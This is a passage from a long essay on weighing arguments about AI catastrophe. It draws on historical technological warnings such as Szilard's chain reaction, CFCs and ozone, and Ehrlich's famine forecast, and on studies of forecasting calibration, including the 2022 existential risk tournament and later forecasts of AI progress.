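Unlike Alexander's professors of archaeology, Beckstead's elite can be wrong, and you can disagree with them if you have evidence that would change their minds. A good way to test your evidence is to try to convince them with it, which Beckstead distinguishes from beating them in an argument. If the world's cleverest creationist debated an ordinary high school student who believed in evolution, the student would lose badly but should hardly change his mind, because he should know that some people could out-argue him from either side. The creationist should notice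 that he persuades very few biologists even though he wins debates.

Beckstead also gives more weight to what people believe than to their reasons for it. In Java, villagers treated night blindness in children by dropping the juice of roasted lamb's liver into their eyes. This baffled visiting researchers until they noticed that the villagers then fed the rest of the liver to the child. Liver is rich in vitamin A, which cures the condition. A visitor who convinced the villagers that the eye drops were useless could have led them to abandon the whole treatment, leaving the children worse off.

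Beckstead wrote that if trustworthy people knew more about effective altruists and similar communities, they would probably take them more seriously, but not enough to justify high confidence in many of the communities' more unusual views. This reasoning counts against great confidence in unusual views about AI.

But he trusts common sense most where people try hard to be right, as they do about their jobs and families, and he expects them to try less hard when the risks and rewards are very far off, as they are with a distant technological catastrophe. He also thinks his method is weakest when a strange idea has a large upside and little downside, and will prove right or wrong fairly soon. This exception helps inventors, but predictions of the end of the world usually can't be tested quickly.

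### Strange and true

Any rule for rejecting strange conclusions has to account for the ones that turned out to be true. In the 1930s Einstein argued that quantum mechanics implied "spooky action at a distance" and took this as a sign that something was wrong with the theory. The Gwern.net essay quotes the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who points out that experiments decades later vindicated quantum mechanics. Einstein had correctly identified a consequence of the theory but was wrong to count it as evidence against the theory.

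The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives a neater pair of examples. Suppose that √2 is a fraction, p/q. Then p² = 2q². The number 2 divides p² an even number of times and 2q² an odd number of times, so some whole number must be both even and odd. Everyone concludes that √2 isn't a fraction. Now suppose that x² + 1 = 0 has a solution. The solution can't be positive or negative, because its square would then be positive, and it can't be zero. Mathematicians could have concluded that there is no such number, but instead they called it *i* and built a large part of modern mathematics on it.

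Gowers asks how a reader is supposed to tell the difference between a number that is both odd and even and the number *i*. One answer is that "odd" means "not even", so a number that is both would be a contradiction. The number *i* conflicts only with the assumption that every number is positive, negative or zero, which mathematicians can give up while keeping almost everything they want from arithmetic.

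Human extinction by machines is strange in the way the imaginary number *i* once was, because it conflicts with what people are used to but not with anything they know. Moore's reversal therefore doesn't apply, and Cegłowski's "preposterous" can mean at most that the conclusion starts with a low probability. Being consistent with what people know is no reason to believe the conclusion, since the existence of Atlantis is consistent with arithmetic too. Lists of absurd ideas that came true are also misleading, because people remember Einstein's mistake but forget most of the false theories like Velikovsky's.

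### Strange to whom?

The starting probability depends on who judges how strange the conclusion is. Alexander notes that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird. Educated opinion can also be wrong. A law student commenting on Slate Star Codex described how almost everyone involved in American eugenics, up to the Supreme Court, had convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*, the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic who gave no reasons. He may have been unable to refute the arguments, or may just have been lucky. Anyone at the time who deferred to accomplished and well-educated people could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

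A claim that seems strange to the public may also be ordinary to specialists. A commenter on *Common sense as a prior* gave the example of Blu-ray discs. Several film studios chose the format partly for its copy protection, which an analyst said would take ten years to crack. Within a month of the first protected discs, anyone could buy software that copied them. The commenter contrasted business people's confidence with the opinion of professional cryptographers. A studio executive should have asked a cryptographer whether it was absurd to predict that the protection would fail at once.

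With AI it is harder to know whom to ask, because different steps in the argument require different expertise. The experts whose opinions Bostrom summarised already took human-level machine intelligence seriously, so that step was much less strange to them than to most of the public in 2014. But knowing how to build such a machine doesn't make someone an expert on whether humanity would survive it. Much as most theologians believed in God before they studied theology, most of the people who have studied that question longest chose it because they were already worried.

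*Ingroup deference*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if members of a community held an unusual belief from the beginning, their agreement now may only reflect who joined. An outsider who learns this should move back towards the opinions of people outside the community. The members' agreement is better evidence if they came to the belief after studying the question.

These choices can matter more than the argument itself. Suppose two people read the same case for AI catastrophe and agree that it is five times as likely to look this good if its conclusion is true as if it is false. One starts from the general public's estimate of 1% and ends up at about 5%, while the other starts from worried specialists' estimate of 20% and ends up at about 56%. Rereading the argument won't bring them closer, because they already agree on how strong it is. They would need some other evidence,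 such as how often warnings of this kind have come true.

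## How have past arguments about technological catastrophe turned out?

People argued about disasters that nobody had seen long before anyone worried about AI, and some of their arguments are now old enough to judge. Eight well-known cases had very different outcomes. In each, it matters which steps of the argument people had tested, how confident they were, and how long they had to wait to find out whether they were right.

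### Szilard's missing element

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most famous nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine" (quoted in The New York Review of Books). The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard objected that Rutherford couldn't know what someone else might invent. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. Neutrons have no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus doesn't repel them. Szilard reasoned that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, one reaction would cause two, two would cause four, and a large enough lump of it could run a power station or explode.

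The reasoning was right, but Szilard didn't know of any such element. On his blog, Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein examines the secret patent that Szilard filed in 1934. In one of the patent's schemes, carbon and beryllium pass neutrons back and forth. This would require pairs of neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed, and the reaction would not grow. In another, beryllium turns one neutron into two, but this uses up energy instead of releasing it. Wellerstein thinks it would have been completely reasonable in 1934 to dismiss the patent as too speculative.

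On 21 December 1938, Szilard himself wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his letter.

After that, Szilard could test the argument at little cost. Enrico Fermi was sceptical at first and put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn showed in an afternoon that splitting uranium gives off neutrons. Szilard and Fermi then became convinced that a mixture of uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction, until a visiting physicist, George Placzek, pointed out their mistake. Szilard turned to graphite, which later worked.

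Szilard was right, but his efforts were not very effective. Katja Grace studied them for MIRI, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions. The patent neither kept the idea secret nor drew the military's attention to it. Szilard and Einstein did alert President Roosevelt in 1939, but the committee Roosevelt set up doesn't seem to be why the American bomb programme later sped up.

### A warmer Sweden

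In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5–6 °C. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation rising from the ground and sends some of it back down, so more of the gas should mean more warmth. Climate scientists now put the figure at about 3 °C. The historian Weart, in *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming*, calls the calculations "almost worthless", because Arrhenius had poor measurements of how the gas absorbs radiation and could only crudely estimate the effects of clouds and water vapour. *By the Light of the Silvery Moon* is kinder, suggesting that he may have been lucky with the number but had the right approach.

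Arrhenius mainly wanted to explain the ice ages, not to warn anyone. His *On the influence of carbonic acid in the air upon the temperature* contains no explicit prediction that burning fuel would warm the planet, though he made one in later work. According to *The Discovery of Global Warming*, he thought doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would take perhaps 3,000 years at the rate people then burned fuel. People have already raised the level by about half.

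For the next fifty years, most experts who considered the theory thought they had good reasons to reject it. Weart describes three:

- The oceans hold 50 times as much carbon dioxide as the air, so they would soak up nearly all of the extra gas.
- In laboratory tubes, a little carbon dioxide blocked almost as much radiation as a lot, so adding more could make little difference.
- Water vapour already blocked the same wavelengths.

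Any one of these objections would have been enough to defeat the theory, but all three were wrong. Two failed together because both relied on crude measurements of how gases absorb radiation at sea level. Better instruments in the 1940s showed that the absorption has gaps in the thin upper air, that the most important wavelengths for carbon dioxide and water vapor don't quite coincide, and that the stratosphere is very dry. The third failed when the oceanographer Roger Revelle worked out that the chemistry of sea water lets the ocean's surface take up only about a tenth as much extra carbon dioxide as a simple calculation would suggest.

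The reassurance about black holes at CERN's collider also rested on several arguments, any one of which would be enough. The reassurance about the climate was so much weaker because hardly anyone had checked it. When the engineer Guy Stewart Callendar argued in 1938 that carbon dioxide was already warming the world, he had to rely on absorption measurements from 1905 and 1911.

The people who revived the theory also made mistakes. Gilbert Plass's computer calculations of 1955 showed that extra carbon dioxide would trap more radiation, but he later predicted that temperatures would rise by more than 3 °F by the end of the century. That was more than twice the actual warming.

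### A hole that no model showed

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly react with anything, so they last long enough to reach the stratosphere. Sunlight there breaks them apart, releasing chlorine, which destroys ozone.

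Scientists could test much of this chain without waiting for the catastrophe. Measurements had already shown that almost all the CFCs ever made were still in the air. Molina told the Academy of Achievement that later experiments found the gases and their breakdown products in the stratosphere, but that natural fluctuations in ozone made any loss hard to detect.

The forecasts of how much ozone would disappear were much less reliable. The Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (1986) gives the original warning as an eventual loss of 20–30%, though another passage implies a figure not far above 10%. The estimate fell as chemists measured the reactions more accurately. By 1984 the accepted figure was 2–4% sometime in the next century, and the threat seemed to have gone away.

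Then, in 1985, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica every spring. Donald Heath's satellite instrument had recorded the same loss, but he had thought the instrument was faulty. By October of that year, the ozone there was about 45% below normal. Rowland said that none of the models showed such a loss, and Molina said the location also surprised him. The models had left out reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds that form in the polar winter. So although the original mechanism was correct, scientists' predictions had moved further from what was about to happen over Antarctica as they calculated the loss more carefully.

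The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had seen the damage. Other countries joined it in limiting CFCs under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The World Meteorological Organization expects the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 (*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). Progress is uneven, and the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. But a NASA scientist quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

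### Would the air burn?

The Los Alamos calculation that Cegłowski admired gave reason to think an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview about it with Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical work. In 1942, Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether a bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release energy, which might cause more fusions until the whole atmosphere had burned. Bethe looked into this possibility and found it "just incredibly unlikely".

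Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in August 1946, a year after the first test. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. At these temperatures, electrons radiate energy very quickly, and most of the radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The three physicists didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate that was almost certainly far too high. Even at that rate, the losses were always greater than the gains. The margin became small at the most extreme temperatures, but heating enough air that much would take a far bigger bomb than any then under consideration. Even with such a bomb, a further cooling effect would stop the reaction.

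Cegłowski thought the physicists could be confident because they understood the laws involved. But Wellerstein, in another post on Restricted Data, quotes passages in which Konopinski and his co-authors allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way. They called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". Bethe, however, told Horgan that his only worry during the test was that a part he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

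Many accounts add that the physicists put the odds of destroying the world at three in a million. The figure goes back to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. According to Horgan, Buck reported the odds as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of that figure. Bethe later wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance. The 1946 report compares rates of energy gain and loss but gives no probability, so neither number is a good example of how well physicists can estimate tiny risks.

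The atmosphere did not burn, but this is weak evidence that it was safe, because nobody would be around to discuss it if it had. Physicists found better evidence when they tried to start fusion deliberately. Bethe recalled that in 1942 they expected an atomic bomb to ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, quite easily. It turned out to be very difficult, and the nitrogen in the atmosphere is much harder to fuse than deuterium. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium as the oceans contain.

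### Famine, smoke and grey goo

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. His short argument was that the population was growing fast and food production could not keep up, so there would be famine. The population did grow, from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to about 6.1 billion in 2000, but food production kept up, largely because of new varieties of wheat and rice. India had a record wheat harvest in the year the book appeared. There were terrible famines in the 1970s, including one in Bangladesh, but nothing on the scale Ehrlich predicted.

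In January 1991, the astronomer Carl Sagan and several colleagues warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke could disrupt the climate far away and damage harvests in Asia. Soot absorbs sunlight, so they expected the smoke to warm, rise into the stratosphere and stay there. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. The sky over the Persian Gulf went dark at midday and the temperature dropped, but very little smoke rose high enough to spread around the world, and harvests in Asia were not damaged. Sagan later included the forecast in a list of his mistakes.

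In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler warned about tiny machines that could assemble things atom by atom. If people built them, some might be able to copy themselves using whatever they found in nature. They could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust, or "grey goo". In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturers would have no use for machines that could copy themselves in the wild. They also argued that such machines would be difficult to design, so nobody was likely to make one by accident, although someone might do it on purpose. Nobody has yet built the machines, so events have not refuted this warning as they refuted Ehrlich's and Sagan's. Drexler played it down because he had found a weak step in his own argument.

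### The bug that people fixed

Early programmers often stored years as two digits to save memory, so many programs would treat the year 2000 as 1900. Predictions ranged from a nuisance to power cuts, bank failures and worse. By common estimates, businesses and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

Anyone could confirm the fault by setting a computer's clock forward and watching programs fail. Some faults survived the repairs. For example, a computer in Sheffield got the ages of pregnant women wrong and so gave some of them the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

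It is much harder to know whether disaster would have followed if nobody had acted. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy, which prepared much less, also had few problems. This suggests that some of the money was wasted, but those countries also received repaired software from international suppliers, and some relied less on old computer systems. No comparable modern economy went entirely without repairs, so there is no direct evidence of what would have happened.

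A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can look like a false alarm. People could see that the ozone warning was right only because the ozone hole appeared before CFCs were under control.

### What separated the good arguments from the bad?

| Argument | What people had and hadn't tested | Confidence | Outcome | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard, chain reaction (1933) | Neutrons exist; no element known to multiply them | High hopes, abandoned in 1938 | Right | About 6 years |
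| Arrhenius, carbon dioxide (1896) | The gas absorbs infrared; effect in real air uncertain | Exact figure, no alarm | Right in substance, badly wrong about timing | About 60 years |
| Molina and Rowland, ozone (1974) | CFCs build up in the air; ozone loss not yet visible | Firm about the mechanism, shifting forecasts of the loss | Right, but worse over Antarctica than any model showed | 11 years |
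| Los Alamos, burning air (1942) | Radiation losses understood; nitrogen fusion not measured | Bethe certain, the written report less so | Right | 3 years |
| Ehrlich, famine (1968) | Population growing; limit on food untested | Near certainty | Wrong | About 10 years |
| Sagan and colleagues, oil smoke (1991) | Soot absorbs sunlight; height of smoke unknown | A serious danger | Local effects only | Months |
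| Drexler, grey goo (1986) | Living cells copy themselves; no such machine exists | A possibility | Played down by Drexler | Still unknown |
| Year 2000 bug | Programs failed in tests; wider collapse untested | From nuisance to collapse | Few failures after repairs | Never fully |

The ozone argument was right even though it had at least five steps, compared with about three in Ehrlich's, so length does not explain why Ehrlich was wrong. His mistake was to be nearly certain of a step for which he had little evidence.

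Established theory helped, but less than Cegłowski's remarks about Los Alamos suggest. Sagan and his colleagues used sound physics and still misjudged how high the smoke would go. Szilard was right five years before anyone knew about the reaction his idea needed. Knowing the relevant laws seems to have helped most when people could use them to set a limit, as Konopinski and his co-authors did by assuming an absurdly high rate of fusion. It helps less in predicting a particular outcome of a complicated process.

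Incentives are a poor guide to who was right. Rowland complained that the CFC industry "jumped all over those low numbers" when the ozone forecasts fell, and consultants made a lot of money from fear of the year 2000 bug. But Bethe was right about the safety of the bomb he was helping to build. In 1946, before the first underwater test, the physicist Percy Bridgman worried that a bomb might ignite the sea. He wrote that to an outsider, the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". Bridgman admitted that he knew little about nuclear physics. His suspicion was reasonable, but he could not determine from it whether the sea would ignite.

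The warnings that held up and those that failed differ most clearly in what happened when people checked the uncertain steps. Szilard found his neutrons, chemists found CFCs in the stratosphere, and better instruments removed the objections to Arrhenius. Measurements of crop yields contradicted Ehrlich, and measurements of the smoke's height contradicted Sagan. This is partly a truism, since a wrong argument will usually fail if people check it enough. It also wouldn't have helped anyone in 1934, when Szilard's patent had no more experimental support than grey goo has now. But it suggests asking anyone who gives a warning which step is the most doubtful and what could be observed about it before the disaster. Sagan's argument, for example, depended on the height of the smoke, which a pilot could measure. If someone can't name any such observation, accepting their warning requires much more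 trust.

### Scoring the futurists

Eight famous cases can't show how often such arguments are right. People remember Szilard because he was right and Ehrlich because he was so confidently wrong, but they forget thousands of duller forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that writers list a few impressive successes to argue that people can predict the distant future, or a few embarrassing failures to argue that they can't.

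Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, looked for better evidence in studies that had scored large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found only a few, all with serious limitations. He then commissioned a new study from the researchers who had done one of the most transparent ones, but found its results difficult to learn from too.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer would count. Others are precise enough to score. A forecaster in 1972 expected carbon dioxide to reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 369. But hardly any forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they were well calibrated.

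The difficulty of the questions also matters. Anyone can build an excellent record by predicting that the world's population will still be above five billion in ten years. In one of the studies Muehlhauser found, Fye and colleagues (2013) concluded that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses. Muehlhauser wasn't convinced by how they estimated a random guesser's success rate. A guesser has a 50% chance on a question with two possible answers, such as whether a president will still be in office, but there is no obvious figure for a prediction like "high-IQ machines by 2000".

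Later attempts have not settled the matter. The EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* lists a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky, "The track record of futurists seems … fine". It relied on a scoring of predictions by just three celebrated science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Later that year, the programmer Dan Luu scored a different group of futurists and found that most had done badly. He also thought the earlier scorers had been too generous to vague predictions. The overall percentages mean little when scorers can disagree this much about forecasts whose dates have passed. And most of the predictions were about things like gadgets and population, so even a reliable score would not show how often warnings of catastrophe come true.

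### The records nobody can keep

Even a complete archive of past warnings could not show how often warnings of human extinction are true, because nobody would survive to record a true one that was ignored. Suppose that people on 1,000 planets hear a well-argued warning that a new machine will kill everyone, that nobody acts on it, and that 300 of the warnings are true. Historians on the 700 surviving planets will find that their warning was false. If only three warnings had been true, historians on the other 997 planets would find the same thing. In either case, survivors could correctly say that "people have always predicted the end of the world, and they have always been wrong."

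Some philosophers think survival is still evidence. John Leslie imagined a man who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen and finds that they have all missed. He could never have observed his own death, but he should still suspect they missed on purpose. If Leslie is right, humanity's survival so far is some reason to think the technologies it has used were not very dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence about a machine that nobody has built.

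The historical record can, however, help a reader estimate how often people make convincing warnings that turn out to be false, as long as she doesn't count problems that people fixed in time as false alarms. To decide how much an argument should change her mind, she also needs to know how often true warnings are convincing. She can never learn this from history in the case of human extinction, because nobody would survive to record a warning that came true.

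Smaller disasters leave survivors who can study them, so they are the best substitute for evidence from disasters that would kill everyone. After the ozone hole appeared, for example, people could measure it and find out why the models had failed to predict it. If a danger to everyone would probably cause many smaller accidents first, the number and severity of those accidents are evidence about the danger. But this works only for dangers that build up gradually. If a nuclear explosion could have ignited the atmosphere, no smaller accidents would have warned of it.

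## Can forecasts of distant catastrophes be shown to be calibrated?

The historical record might show whose probabilities of human extinction to trust, even though it can't show how often warnings of extinction come true. In a 2022 tournament, people with excellent records of predicting ordinary events typically put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI specialists typically put it at 3%. A reader who knew that one group's probabilities usually matched how often the predicted events happened could start from that group's figure.

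### Scoring a forecaster

The best-known way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if it happens and (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

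Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to each of ten events and nine happen. Her calibration is perfect, and her average Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome) is 0.09. If only five happen, her average is 0.41. Of this, 0.16 is the penalty for poor calibration, the square of the gap between 90% and 50%. The other 0.25 arises because she gave the same probability to the events that happened and the ones that didn't. Good calibration alone takes little skill. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, anyone can be perfectly calibrated by announcing a 30% chance of rain every morning.

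Calibration is much harder to check for rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated events a 1% chance, when the true chance is 5%. On average five of them will happen, which would reveal her error. But about 4% of the time at most one will happen, and her record will look fine. With only twenty events, it will look fine 74% of the time. If the true chance is 2%, her estimate is half what it should be, yet even with a hundred events her record will look fine 40% of the time.

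The Brier score also penalizes forecasters too lightly for dismissing a rare event that then happens. A forecast of 1% scores 0.98 and a forecast of one in a million scores 1.00, although the first probability is 10,000 times higher. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them better, at 4.6 and 13.8. But it can do so only after the event, and after human extinction nobody would be left to calculate it.

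### Twenty-five years ahead

Researchers therefore have to test forecasters on other questions and hope that the skill carries over. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has done this for decades. In his large study published in 2005, experts on world politics struggled to beat either people from other fields or a rule that assumed things would keep happening at their usual rate. Accuracy fell as events became more distant, at a rate that varied by region and subject. But most of the questions were about events no more than five years away.

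Tetlock had also asked a few longer-range questions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, once 25 years had passed. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had judged which countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group had also judged which countries' borders would change. The table gives average Brier scores.

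| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: simple rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: simple rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The simple rule assigns every country the same probability, equal to the rate at which such changes actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance. Everyone's errors grew as forecasts extended further ahead, partly because more countries change in 25 years than in five. But after 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was still only half the rule's. On average, they had given a 72% chance to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and a 9% chance to those that didn't. On borders, the specialists did no better than anyone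 else, and after 25 years they barely beat the rule.

Some people can predict some things 25 years ahead, but Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose things that change slowly to give forecasters a reasonable chance. Forecasters could also answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so someone who thought the chance was 1% could not say so, and 65% of all the answers were zero.

In 1997 Tetlock and colleagues also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The proliferation specialists' average answer was 11%, and the others' was 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but a single nuclear attack before 2007 would have reversed the ranking. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody will ever know whether the true risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, there was a 28% chance that no attack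 would occur in those 25 years.

### Four months of argument

The 2022 tournament tried to address this problem by bringing together subject experts and skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the main results. The 169 participants included 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters, who had earned that name by accurately predicting events up to about two years ahead.

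The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could win money for good forecasts and persuasive arguments. Because nobody could check forecasts about 2100, the organisers also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

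In the tournament, a catastrophe meant an event that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, respectively. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

The experts also disagreed among themselves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reproduce the spread in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Those figures differ by a factor of 48, compared with a factor of eight between the medians of the specialists and the superforecasters, so anyone who trusts the specialists still has to choose among them.

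*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. The format may be partly responsible. In comments on the Institute's announcement, participants recalled waiting more than a week for replies and working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Many of the experts had probably heard the case for worry long before, since 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

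But the participants' answers suggest that they also disagreed about something broader than AI. People who gave a high probability to extinction by AI tended to give high probabilities to disasters from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases too. In the spring of 2023, the Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out exactly where they disagreed. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Much of the disagreement came from different general views of how the world works, which arguments about AI were unlikely to change.

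The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. When the Institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", their estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. A member of its staff thought the tournament's participants, who had used percentages, were less prone to this effect. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would be bigger than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

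### The first answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) describes how participants did on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

Both the superforecasters and the AI specialists underestimated progress in AI. On four questions about tests of machines' ability in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that machines achieved, and the AI specialists had given 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The same improvement in language models lies behind all four results, so the four errors are not independent.

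The experts' advantage disappeared on other subjects. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

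Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individually, they were less accurate than a rule that nothing would change and a rule that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. These results reflect less badly on the forecasters than they seem to, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

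The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose views about the rest of the century to trust, but it didn't. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The 38 short-range answers therefore give no reason to prefer 0.38% or 3%, though the two estimates may not be equally good. The next large batch of questions will have answers in 2030.

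### Too slow about AI

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which can build a forecasting record on AI more quickly. The panel launched with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who answer new questions about once a month. The institute has also run panels on whether language models make biological attacks more likely.

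In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd, one of the panel's forecasters, reviewed 18 months of predictions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected AI systems to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026, which was a higher forecast than most. By September they had solved 94%.

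In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when a machine would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, but he thinks it happened in September 2026.

Todd's "almost everyone" is a little too sweeping. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a different set of forecasts. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also right or fairly close on three other tests, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking. So people could predict a year of progress quite well, at least on tests that already existed.

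Forecasters may be poor judges of their own uncertainty. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website how well an AI would place in a programming contest by 2027, and told them to give a range they were 90% sure contained the answer. The ranges were so narrow, and so far apart, that no possible answer could fall inside more than half of them. Carlini could therefore tell in 2025 that his readers were overconfident, two years before anyone knew the answer. This test requires forecasts that rule out some answers, so it can't be used on a forecast of a 3% chance of extinction, which is compatible with either outcome.

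Someone who expected slow AI progress and turned out to be wrong should probably think extinction by AI more likely than before, since powerful machines will be around for more of the century. But the increase may be modest. If Carlsmith had been certain, instead of 65% sure, that people could build the systems he worried about by 2070, his estimate would have risen from about 5% to about 8%. It would rise further if faster progress leaves people less time to make the systems safe, but judging that requires a separate view of how hard it is to make them safe, which no mathematics test can provide.

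The tournament participants who worried most about AI and those who worried least gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 questions about the near future. They expected much the same AI systems, and disagreed more about the effects of those systems than about how quickly AI would advance.

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania similarly distinguishes AI's abilities from its effects. He thinks predictions of very fast AI improvement have clearly been right, but asks where the job losses and economic growth are. Todd agrees that these effects are still small, and notes that most forecasters expected them to be small at this point. Someone can therefore have an excellent record of predicting what AI will be able to do without having any record of predicting its effects on the world.

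### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. A government that wants to restrict something people value, such as the free release of AI models, has to be able to explain why, and it can't do that with a number nobody can justify. They consider three ways to justify such an estimate and reject each.

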